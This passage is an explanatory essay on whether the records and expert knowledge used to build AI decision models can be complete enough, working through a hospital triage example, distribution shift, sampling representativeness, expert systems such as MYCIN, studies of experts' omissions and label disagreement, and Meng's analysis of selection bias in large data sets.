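# Whether the data and expertise behind AI decision models can be complete enough for real-life situations

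## What decision models are built from and what "complete enough" means

A decision model is a system that takes in facts about a case and recommends, ranks or makes decisions. Banks use such models to approve loans, hospitals use them to flag patients who are getting worse, and weather services use them to decide when to issue a warning. Most are now built with machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from recorded cases instead of a person writing it by hand. Experts still shape the result, because they choose what goes into the records and often supply the answers that the program has to reproduce. Decision models are therefore built from both recorded cases and expert knowledge, and both leave things out. Whether they can still be complete enough for real use depends heavily on what "complete" means, and people who argue about it often use the word differently.

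### From a question to a ranked list

Take an imaginary hospital that wants a program to rank the people in its emergency waiting room by urgency. No computer can look up "urgency" in a record, so the development team has to swap it for a question with a recorded answer. They choose this one: did the patient go to intensive care, or die, within 24 hours of arriving? (Something has already gone missing. A man with a kidney stone is in agony, and his answer is "no".)

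Next the team picks the variables, the facts the model will get about each patient: age, pulse, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen level and main complaint. Every past patient also needs a ground-truth label, the answer that the team treats as correct. Here the label comes from the hospital's files. If the team had asked senior nurses to grade old cases instead, the model would have learned to imitate the nurses. Labels reflect the habits of the people who make them. *Limitations*, a guidance page from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes a company whose program for filtering job applications learned from ten years of the company's own biased hiring. The program marked down CVs that contained the word "women's".

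The hospital has records of 10,000 past patients. The team sets 2,000 aside and uses the other 8,000 to fit the model. The fitting procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model (in the simplest kind, one weight per variable) until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The team then runs the model on the 2,000 records it set aside. This held-out test shows whether the model has merely memorised its training cases.

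Last, somebody decides whether nurses see the scores and whether they may overrule them. In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) treats every step as a human decision, from choosing which decision to support to deciding what an organisation does with the output. The last step is easy to forget. In a review that Meyer cites, clinicians used decision support in only 34.2% of the events where they could have.

### Two ways to score the model

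Suppose ten of the held-out patients look like this, with the model's score above and the truth below.

| Score | 95 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 60 | 52 | 41 | 33 | 20 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill? | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Two ill patients and eight others make 16 pairs of one ill patient and one other. The ill patient who scored 95 outscores all eight others, and the one who scored 74 outscores six. The model therefore ranks 14 of the 16 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.875, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

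Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. If the hospital sounds an alarm at any score above 70, it gets four alarms, two of them for people who are critically ill, so the positive predictive value is 50%. AUROC measures the ranking, regardless of where the hospital sets its alarm. A nurse who has to answer the alarms cares much more about the positive predictive value than about AUROC.

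### Four gaps

The held-out patients came from the same hospital as the training patients. Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that a model can do well on such cases and still have learned a pattern that fails where people intend to use it. External validation, which tests a model on cases from another place, time or population, is harder to pass, and some hospital models have done badly on it. The imaginary hospital's records can be inadequate for the model in four separate ways.

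Some situations are missing from the data. The hospital sends children to a clinic across town, so it has no records of two-year-olds with fevers. One night the clinic is closed, and a two-year-old with a fever arrives at the hospital. The model will still produce a score, because its formula gives a result for any patient.

Some facts about a case are never measured. Suppose two fifty-year-old men come in with stomach pain and a pulse of 95, and their records are identical. One is grey and sweating, but the form has no field for that. If one in ten patients with this record is critically ill, the most accurate risk a model can give either man is 10%, no matter how many past patients it learned from.

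Some outcomes are missing from the training data. If a doctor sends a woman home and she dies there that night, she is labeled as having survived unless someone links the hospital's files to the death register. The model then learns that patients like her are safe.

Experts also have tacit knowledge, which is skill they use but cannot fully put into words. For example, a nurse with twenty years in the job glances across the room and moves a patient to the front, and when asked why, she says he looked wrong. Tacit knowledge differs from an unmeasured fact. A camera could record the patient's grey skin, but the hospital would still lack the nurse's way of weighing it against everything else she saw.

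*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) describes the general problem as three overlapping circles: what the real system requires, what the data contain, and what the model has learned. Ordinary testing compares the model with the data, so the score doesn't reflect requirements missing from both. The paper lists missing cases, missing features and wrong labels as separate modelling flaws, a useful distinction because each needs a different repair. Records of 10,000 more patients from the same hospital would still include no children, no field for skin colour, no deaths at home and none of the nurse's judgement. Adding children from elsewhere would fill the gap in situations but not the other gaps.

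### When the cases change

The training distribution is the mix of situations that the training cases came from, including how often each situation occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between that mix and the one the model meets in use. Machine learning is normally based on the assumption that there is no shift. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand, who thought this assumption "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

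Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. The shift can take three forms, depending on what moves and what stays put.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose 80% of the training patients were under 65, and the model misjudges 4% of them and 15% of older patients. Its overall error is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 15% = 6.2%. In a retirement town where 70% of patients are 65 or older, the same model's error would be 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 15% = 11.7%. The model and the illnesses are the same, but more of the patients are in the age group it misjudges more often.

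Under label shift, the base rate P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays fixed, so ill patients look the same as before, and so do well ones. The ten-patient example had four other patients for each critically ill one. Suppose a walk-in clinic has forty for each, with the same spread of scores. The alarm still catches both ill patients, but the two false alarms become twenty, and the positive predictive value drops from 50% to 2 in 22, or 9%. The AUROC is still 0.875 (140 of 160 pairs), so a developer who reports only the AUROC won't show this drop. Label shift is fairly easy to correct, since anyone who knows the new base rate can recalculate the risks.

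Concept shift is worse, because P(y|x) changes in a way that no change of base rate explains. Suppose 5 out of every 100 patients with a cough and a slightly low oxygen level used to need intensive care, but after a new virus arrives, 30 do. If the hospital sees the same number of these patients as before, with the same readings, the model's inputs look normal and it still predicts 5%. The change shows up only in the outcomes, which come in late. Real shifts tend to mix the three forms.

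### What "representative" means

The usual advice is to collect representative data. That sounds like a precise request, and it isn't one. The statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller (1979), in *Representative sampling*, began a series of four papers on the ambiguity of the term, which ended with a history of it, *Representative Sampling, IV* (1980). Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, take over the six uses that Kruskal and Mosteller found. Three of them matter most for decision models. A sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion. It can give coverage, with some members of every type in whatever proportion. Or it can be a random draw, in which no selective force favoured anyone. (The remaining uses are a typical specimen, a placeholder for a sampling method described later, and plain praise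 with nothing behind it.)

A data set can be complete enough in one sense and not in another. Suppose one emergency patient in a hundred is a child. A sample of 100 patients that matches this proportion includes only one child, which makes it useless for learning about children. A sample of 50 children and 50 adults covers both groups but doesn't match the proportions of actual patients. A random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of including no children at all (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) gives a real example of a sample that didn't match its population. The US National Comorbidity Survey came as close to random sampling as was feasible, but its core sample was 47.5% male while the population was 49.1% male. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for the difference.

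The choice of training sample measurably affects a model's accuracy. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used census data on Californians to fit simple linear models that predict income from nine facts, such as age, schooling and weekly hours. They drew one training sample of about 31,000 people as a miniature of the state, matched on age, sex and race. They drew a second sample of the same size for coverage, deliberately over-picking people who had few similar people in the data. When tested on other Californians, the model trained on the miniature was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83. When tested on the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the model trained on the coverage sample was more accurate in 41 of the 50 places, with an average gain of 4% across all of them. The size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. A linear model has only a few weights, so it must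 trade one group's accuracy against another's, and a more flexible model has less need to.

Builders of data sets mostly favour coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 108 papers that introduced new data sets in one track of NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. They counted 66 that appealed to coverage, 15 that appealed to a miniature, and 10 that simply asserted their data were representative.

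### Two positions on completeness

When the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, one critic objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts". Kiær hoped for a sample that would match the population on any question asked later. Chasalow and Levy call this the universal representativeness ideal and judge it impossible, since the match would have to hold for every variable and every combination of variables. They illustrate the problem with Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Congress", in which a committee tries to assemble delegates for all of humanity and finds that only the whole world would be enough.

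One of the two positions is that completeness is impossible because the world exceeds any record of it. Raji, Bender and colleagues take this position in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, writing about the test sets that AI researchers use to measure general ability. "Open-world, universal and neutral datasets don't exist," they write. They compare such test sets to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else", which opens onto the street. Simple counting supports their position. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow about 1.07 billion combinations, and a hospital with 50,000 emergency visits a year would need more than 21,000 years to see each of them once.

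The other position is that nobody needs all those combinations. Most of the thirty facts don't affect whether a given patient can wait, so patients who differ only in those facts can be treated as the same case. Zhao similarly argues that a sample has to match its population only in the features relevant to the question. On this view, data can be complete, but only for a stated purpose. The European Union's AI Act also ties completeness to a system's intended purpose. Raji and colleagues are closer to this view than their museum comparison suggests, because they recommend tests of concrete, well-scoped tasks instead of general benchmarks.

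The claim is useful only if it is specific enough that a test could show it to be false. For the imaginary hospital, the claim might be that the model gives a low score to fewer than 1 in 100 critically ill adults who arrive at the emergency department. To support this with 95% confidence, the team needs about 300 critically ill patients with no misses, because if the model missed 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 patients would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or just under 0.05. If 8% of patients are critically ill, the 2,000 held-out cases include only 160 of them, too few to support the claim even if the model misses none.

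Both sides can agree that no record holds everything, but they disagree about whether anyone can know beforehand which differences matter. Zhao concedes that researchers often study a quantity because they do not know what it depends on, which makes it hard to say when a sample is balanced on the right features. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard accept that data can be "good enough" for an aim, but still call guarantees of representativeness practically impossible when there are many attributes or the population is poorly understood. The records of the 300 patients support conclusions only about similar patients, and only if the labels are correct. If the hospital left skin colour off its form because nobody thought of it, the people who specify what the model needs to cover will miss it too.

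## What experts know but do not put into the model

Only one person at the imaginary hospital, a nurse with twenty years in the job, notices skin colour. The obvious way to fill gaps that a form's designers never thought of is to draw more on what people like her know. Developers have two ways of doing this, and both lose some of what the experts know. They can interview experts and write down the rules they give, or they can have experts label a set of cases and leave a program to work out the rule.

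### Rules from interviews

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes how a doctor answered the program's questions about a patient and received a diagnosis and a recommended treatment. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning that it worked from if-then rules that specialists had supplied. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, shows a user entering a rule in 1974. Under this rule, a bacterium is probably a Bacteroides if it is a gram-negative rod (a shape and a staining result visible under a microscope), grows without oxygen, came from the patient's blood and probably entered through the gut. The user rated the rule's certainty as 9 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the program stored it as 0.9.

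Finding out which rules to enter was harder than entering them. It required a go-between, the knowledge engineer, who had to learn enough medicine to ask the expert sensible questions. The expert told the engineer what to add or change, and the engineer edited the rules and reran some old cases. If an old case now came out wrong, the two discussed it and began again. Otherwise, the expert tried new cases until one came out wrong. They stopped when a substantial number of cases had caused no trouble. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, an account of two other systems of this kind, Bennett and Engelmore call the problem of finding the rules the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

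Collecting expert knowledge is slow, and nobody can tell when it is finished. *Knowledge Engineering* calls the knowledge that an expert system needs "impossible to define as one complete block", so its builders have to add rules case by case, and they stop when the test cases no longer produce errors. The rules are therefore only as complete as the test cases. MYCIN's builders had already had this problem with DENDRAL, an earlier program for chemists. To save memory, they gave it only the facts they expected it to need, and new test cases kept revealing facts it lacked.

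They had also assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others. Some experts couldn't, mostly because of the certainty numbers. A specialist may be sure that one piece of evidence is stronger than a second and weaker than a third, but not know whether to rate it a 6 or a 7. A rule checker for a related system, ONCOCIN, helped a little. It could detect contradictions and some kinds of incompleteness, but it worked from the rules themselves, so it could not find a condition that no rule mentioned.

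McCarthy (1996) gives an example of such a gap in an online essay. When a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. The rules omit the need to treat the diarrhoea. This is hardly tacit knowledge, since any of the specialists could have stated it in one sentence. McCarthy expects that the doctor using MYCIN would know it anyway, so the gap might do no harm in a system that only gives advice, but it could be fatal in one that wrote its own prescriptions.

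### The rowboat and the missing allergy

Specialists cannot list every condition a rule depends on, however thorough they are. McCarthy explains why in *Circumscription* (1980), using the rule that a person with a rowboat can cross a river. The rule holds only if the boat has oars and rowlocks, none of them is broken, and they fit each other. Anyone can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody else will still be able to think of another. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem.

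He illustrates it with an old puzzle in which six people have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. A solver proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told there is no bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter. When shown the correct solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzle's wording rules out none of this, and adding more detail could not rule out everything the solver might think of.

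People cope by assuming that the boat works unless something prevents it, and that the only obstacles are those they have reason to believe in. McCarthy's circumscription formalizes this habit by assuming as few obstacles as the known facts allow. If no leak follows from the facts, a reasoner concludes that the boat is usable, then drops that conclusion if someone adds that the boat has a leak. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a new fact never cancels something already proved. The method is safe by convention in a puzzle, but at a real river its conclusion is a conjecture, which is correct only if the person has taken every relevant fact into account, and the method provides no way to check this.

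McCarthy also considers whether probabilities would help, since bridges and sea monsters are unlikely. He answers that people assume the normal situation before any bridge occurs to them, so they have no list of possibilities to attach probabilities to. Modern decision models do produce probabilities, but his objection still partly applies, because a fact with no field on the hospital's form can't change the probability.

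Databases often rely on a blunter rule, the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is not stated as false. Suppose a hospital's file contains three facts:

- Ana takes warfarin.
- Ben takes warfarin.
- Ana is allergic to penicillin.

The closed-world assumption treats anything missing from a record as false. If Ben's file doesn't mention a penicillin allergy, a doctor using this assumption would conclude that he doesn't have one. Without the assumption, the doctor can't tell from the file. Which of these a doctor should act on depends on whether anybody asked Ben. The assumption is fine for some lists. If a ward keeps a full list of its beds and Ben isn't on it, then he isn't in the ward. But it is dangerous for lists that grow only when somebody remembers to ask. Developers make the same assumption whenever they turn an empty allergy box into a zero before training a model, which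 then learns from data that counts patients as having no allergy if nobody asked them.

### How much surgeons leave out

A good interviewer would get an experienced rower to mention the oars and the leak. Researchers in surgical education have measured how much experts leave out when they describe a task without an interviewer's questions. They use cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that covers each step and decision in a task.

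For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. They knew they were being studied and had been told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. From interviews afterwards, the researchers compiled a checklist of 26 steps and a list of decision points. While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps, and had explained how to do 50%, 30% and 26% of them. They had described 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions.

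These percentages mix what experts can't put into words with what they don't bother to say. The checklist begins with getting the patient's consent and making sure the equipment works, and a surgeon who leaves those steps out in front of a trainee may just think they're obvious. Either way, someone writing rules would be missing one. The list also came from interviews with the same three surgeons, because there was no accepted standard. A step that all three left out even under questioning would not have been counted as an omission.

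Writing a decision down doesn't always capture it. One of the surgeon's decisions on the list is how much you can push without causing harm. A trainee who reads it learns that there is a limit, but not what the limit feels like.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) improved on the design by having three more surgeons help establish the reference list. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. Three experts who taught it left out, on average, 71% of the background knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and they explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. In the interviews, prompting raised the share of the 46 listed steps that an expert described from 44% to 66%. Even after prompting by a trained interviewer, a typical expert's account still lacked a third of the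 list, so a developer who relies on one expert is taking a considerable risk.

The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic. A beginning surgeon recites the steps, but after some years the steps merge and the surgeon no longer has conscious access to them. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that recovering them takes 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise captured. At that rate, capturing forty hours of a specialist's practice would take most of a working year.

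### Labels from experts

Labels seem to avoid this problem. A radiologist marks the scans that contain a tumour, and the program finds the pattern without her having to explain how she recognises one. Her marks should capture her skill whether or not she can describe it.

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), followed a large US hospital as it tried out five tools of this kind. Between January and November 2019 they sat in on 31 meetings and interviewed some of the 23 managers involved, most of whom were practising radiologists. The managers picked the tools largely on their reported accuracy, then tested each one on the hospital's own cases. The scores below are AUROCs, except the brain tumour tool's, which is a similar measure of how well two outlines match.

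| Tool | Reported score | Labels behind the score | Yardstick in the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines by one of four experts, which a neuroradiologist then revised | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one breast radiologist |
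| Sorting chest X-rays by urgency | 0.85 to 0.97 | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist, with some biopsies and follow-up |

None of the five tools met expectations in the pilots. The brain tumour tool marked irrelevant tissue, and one manager complained that it took "half the scalp with it". Lebovitz and colleagues report reactions like this one rather than accuracy figures, so it is unclear how far accuracy dropped.

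They attribute this to labels that recorded the experts' conclusions but left out the working practices that make those conclusions trustworthy. A radiologist reading a mammogram compares it with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. The experts who labeled cases for the mammogram tool looked only at the current image, because the developers wanted a like-for-like comparison with the software. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images, without clinical facts that the hospital's doctors considered very important. For bone age, different hospitals teach different atlases and methods, so the tool may have learned a standard that this hospital didn't use.

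The explanation fits some of the tools better than others. Two of them had biopsy results, which depend little on opinion, among their training labels, and they disappointed as well. Distribution shift could explain some of the poor results, since several tools came from elsewhere. The pilots could also have contributed, because they mostly judged the tools against one or two local radiologists. One manager said the mammogram tool was wrong in a lot of cases and the radiologist was wrong in a lot of others. The study examined how managers made decisions, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

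Much of what was missing was also explicit rather than tacit knowledge. Any radiologist can say "look at the earlier images", and a developer can supply those images to a model. Like the unmeasured facts in the hospital form example, this omission could be fixed by adding inputs. The way a radiologist weighs a faint change against an old scar is harder to supply, and the study doesn't separate these two kinds of missing knowledge.

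Three of the five tools went forward anyway. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so managers could accept false alarms as long as it didn't miss urgent cases. One manager thought the existing method for brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would be an improvement. The two breast cancer tools stalled because managers couldn't tell what benefit would offset the errors and, with ultrasound, the extra time. The hospital was judging whether each tool was complete enough for a particular job, so a tool with flawed labels could still qualify.

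### When experts disagree

Another weakness of labels is that experts give different answers to the same case. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research putting diagnostic errors at 10 to 20% of cases, and other work finding that first mammograms miss up to 12% of US breast cancers. Even the same radiologist may give different bone ages when she sees the same X-ray twice.

Experts' labeling mistakes distort the accuracy figures as well as the training. If the expert who labels the test cases is right 90% of the time, a perfect model would agree with her on 90% of them. A model that had learned to copy her, mistakes included, would agree on 100% and appear more accurate. Using two experts helps if they err independently. On yes-or-no questions, two such experts would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and when they agreed they would be wrong in only about 1 case in 80. But experts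 who trained on the same textbook tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. Averaging experts' answers can hide their disagreement altogether. If one radiologist puts a child's bone age at ten and another at twelve, the averaged label is eleven, which neither of them believes.

The same problem arises outside medicine. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked experienced mathematics tutors to score replies to pupils who had made a mistake. Six tutors scored each reply. The reliability of their average was 0.81 for one set of replies and 0.77 for another, where 1 would mean that scores differ only because the replies do. Those figures are good, but they apply to the average of six tutors. For a single tutor, the standard formula, r₆ / (6 − 5r₆), gives about 0.42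 and 0.36. If a developer paid one tutor to label each reply, more of the variation in the labels would come from the tutor's quirks and random noise than from the quality of the replies.

With enough money, a developer can have a panel of experts label each case, or record the range of their answers in the label instead of forcing a single one. Neither helps much when the experts all miss the same thing. To catch those errors, the developer needs an outcome that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a biopsy result, and many decisions never produce one.

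### Learning from what experts do

Cho and colleagues' main result directly addresses the bottleneck. If experts can't explain what they do, perhaps a program can produce the explanation by observing them work.

The researchers started from 700 real tutoring conversations with children in the first five grades, collected by an earlier team. Each conversation ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, to which an expert teacher had added the reply they would have given. The earlier team had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and reduced their account to three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. The researchers aimed to improve on that account.

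Cho and colleagues then prompted GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to extract the thinking process of expert mathematics teachers in three ways. The first version used no conversations, only the model's general training. The second used 320 conversations and let the model set out the steps in any form. The third used the same conversations but required three steps, like the human account. The researchers recruited people online who had no experience of tutoring mathematics. Each person read one set of guidance or none, then replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is the expert's score minus the novice's for the same mistake.

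| Guidance | Novices | Gap to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps, from conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| The experts' own account | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, from conversations, any format | 91 | −0.09 |

The last group scored about half a point higher than the group that read the experts' own account, a statistically significant difference. It also did better than each of the other groups, which suggests that the model needed both the recorded behaviour and the freedom to describe it in its own way. When the researchers had models write the replies themselves, Claude 3 Haiku, an older, weaker model from early 2024, did worse with the steps it had extracted than with the experts' account. GPT-4o is also well behind the models of late 2026, so newer models could score higher.

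The best guidance mostly made the novices warmer. It improved their caring score by 0.82 points compared with the experts' account, while the difference in usefulness was small enough to be chance. The second of GPT-4o's eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and around 60% of the replies in that group opened with something like "Good try". The experts had also suggested "encourage the student", so it's a stretch to call this knowledge they couldn't articulate. But it was one option in a long list, and a novice has no way of knowing to use it nearly every time. The model recovered useful information about how often and when experts do something, which experts seem to be poor at reporting.

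In a second check, when GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from a college web page on correcting students did about as well overall as the steps it had extracted from the conversations. The tips scored higher on caring but 0.40 points lower on usefulness. So the conversations did contain something specific to teaching mathematics, but the overall score was a poor way to detect it. GPT-4o's scores correlated well with those of eight experienced tutors on caring (0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The pupils' mistakes came from old transcripts, so the scores did not measure whether any child learned.

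Tutoring by text is close to ideal for this method because the transcript contains nearly everything the tutor saw and did. Cho and colleagues note that expert behaviour in mathematics tutoring is relatively observable and structured. In radiology, the usual record contains an image and a verdict, but not the earlier scans the doctor opened or her call to a colleague. A video of a colonoscopy shows the camera moving but not the resistance the surgeon feels. A triage nurse may move a patient up the queue because the patient's skin is an unhealthy colour, but the computer logs only the move. If a hospital recorded more of this, with force sensors, cameras and logs of which images a doctor opens, the tutoring result would give some reason for optimism. A model given only the verdicts is back to learning from labels. Even a perfect record of behaviour shows what experts do, including their mistakes,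 and it is often hard to tell from past decisions whether they worked.

### When no expert knows

All of this assumes that somebody has the knowledge. The surgeon can feel how hard to push, and an interviewer or a sensor can in principle capture that. But some gaps exist because nobody has the knowledge. An interviewer who asked every emergency doctor in the world about patients with a cough in 2018 would have learned nothing about COVID-19.

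Lebovitz and colleagues say their warning applies most strongly to cases like the pandemic. Hospitals quickly adopted AI tools for decisions about COVID-19 patients, including whom to send home, while specialists were still learning how the disease behaved. Researchers later found serious flaws in many of the early algorithms. Even the best doctors available would have been guessing when they labeled the data, and a model trained on their actions would have learned how experienced doctors act when they don't know the right answer.

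An expert who can't give a rule may have knowledge they can't put into words, or may simply not know. One way to tell is to compare experts with beginners on cases where the outcome eventually becomes clear. If the experts do reliably better, they know something, and it's worth the effort to find out what. If they do no better, interviews and labels have no expert knowledge to capture, and the developer has to wait for outcomes or reason from what people know about the underlying causes.

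Experts can still use their judgment in a new situation. In the first week of a new disease, a nurse knows no more about its course than the model does, but she can see that a patient looks grey even though the model has given him a low risk score.

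## Situations missing from the data

Unlike the nurse, the model relies only on the hospital's files, which can fail to cover a situation in two ways. A kind of patient may appear at the wrong frequency, for example if children are one patient in a hundred but only one record in a thousand, or may not appear at all. The two problems need different mathematics and different repairs. If the records include one child, a developer can count that child ten times, although the model then depends on a single case for that group. This kind of weighting can't help if the records include no children.

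### How much a skewed sample is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, started from a question an agency had put to him. Should it trust a survey of 5% of a population more than an administrative file covering 80% of it? The answer comes from an identity for the error of an average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average in the records minus the average in the whole population. The symbol f is the share of the population in the records. The symbol σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest across the population, which measures how much people differ. It is 0 if everyone has the same value, and 0.5 for a yes-or-no fact that is true of half the population. The symbol ρ is the correlation, across the population, between the quantity and a number that is 1 for people in the records and 0 for everyone else. It is zero if the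 quantity has no bearing on who gets recorded, and positive if people with high values are more likely to be in the records.

The identity follows from simple algebra. Let R be the ones and zeros and G the quantity. The average in the records is the population average of R × G divided by f, the population average of R. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula. The derivation doesn't depend on how the records came about, so the formula holds for any data set in which the recorded values are correct.

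Suppose a population has one million people, half of them with high blood pressure, and a health service has records for 100,000 of the million. Then f is 0.1, the square root is 3 and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.015, and the records show 51.5% with high blood pressure instead of 50%. A slight difference in selection is enough to cause this error, as the records include 10.3% of people with high blood pressure and 9.7% of people without it.

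A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting that equal to 0.015 gives m = (0.5/0.015)², or about 1,100. The 100,000 records therefore estimate this average about as accurately as 1,100 randomly drawn ones would. The usual margin of error accounts for the number of records but ignores ρ, so an analyst would report 51.5%, give or take 0.3 points, when the estimate is actually off by 1.5 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

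The table keeps ρ at 0.01 and σ at 0.5, and changes only how many of the million people are in the file.

| Records | Share of population | Error in percentage points | Random sample with a similar error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 5.0 | about 100 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1.5 | about 1,100 |
| 500,000 | 50% | 0.5 | about 10,000 |
| 800,000 | 80% | 0.25 | about 40,000 |

So the agency's question has no general answer. In this population, a truly random 5% sample has 50,000 people and is slightly more informative than the 80% file. In a country of 100 million, the 5% sample would have five million people, while the 80% file would still be only as informative as about 40,000 random records if ρ stayed the same. Random sampling makes ρ shrink as the population grows, to a typical size of 1/√N for a population of N, but nothing similar happens with a file of whoever happened to turn up.

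Reducing ρ also helps more than adding records. If the health service doubles its file to 200,000 people and ρ stays the same, the file goes from being as informative as 1,100 random records to being as informative as 2,500. If it halves ρ instead, the file becomes as informative as about 4,400 random records.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the records alone, because everyone in the file has a 1 and there is nobody to compare them with. An analyst needs an outside figure, such as a census or an election result. Meng used the result of the 2016 US presidential election to check the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a survey that had understated support for Donald Trump, and arrived at a ρ of about −0.005. He calculates that with a ρ of this size, even a survey of 1% of all eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only about as informative as answers from 400 randomly chosen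 voters. The value of ρ also depends on the question. A hospital's file might give a nearly perfect estimate of patients' average age but a badly skewed estimate of how many of them smoke.

A decision model predicts individual cases, which Meng treats as a harder problem than estimating averages. But developers also report an important average, the share of test cases that the model gets wrong. The identity applies to this average if G is 1 for each person the model misjudges and 0 for everyone else. Suppose a model misjudges 10% of a population, so that σ is 0.3, and the test cases are 1% of that population. If the people it misjudges are slightly less likely to be among the test cases, with a ρ of −0.01, the test will show an error rate of about 7%.

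### Three surveys and one count

In early 2021, researchers had a rare chance to calculate ρ publicly, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was compiling counts of vaccine doses while several surveys were asking Americans whether they had had one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of adults with the CDC's count of first doses.

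| Survey | Answers per round | How it found people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | Households with an email address or mobile number on file | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 | A panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who had no internet | 4.2 points |

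The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Census survey's intervals missed it in almost every round. Bradley and colleagues calculate that by April the 250,000 weekly answers from Facebook users were worth fewer than 10 random ones. A random sample of ten people is typically off by about 16 points (0.5/√10), and the Facebook survey's error was about that large. Slight selection is enough to produce such an error. The United States has roughly 250 million adults, so f was about 0.001, and a ρ of only 0.01 produces an error of 0.01 × 31.6 × 0.5, or 16 points.

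The CDC's count was also flawed, because states reported doses late. Even if the count was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error in May was still large, between 14 and 20 points.

The Facebook survey's bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated the trend. This weakens a better defence of the survey, which is that its organisers intended it for comparisons between places and over time, where a constant bias would cancel out. Comparisons between states were poor in March, when the rank correlation with the CDC's ordering was 0.31 (1 would mean the same order). By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, so the survey was a fair guide to which states were ahead, even though it was far off on how many people had been vaccinated.

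Part of the error arose because the Facebook survey's weights ignored education and race. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and even after weighting, their share of the sample was nearly 20 percentage points too low. The Census survey weighted on both education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Weighting can correct only for recorded differences, and vaccinated people within each group must have been more likely to answer for reasons the weights didn't capture. Bradley and colleagues suggest political leaning as one possibility.

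### Empty cells and missing rows

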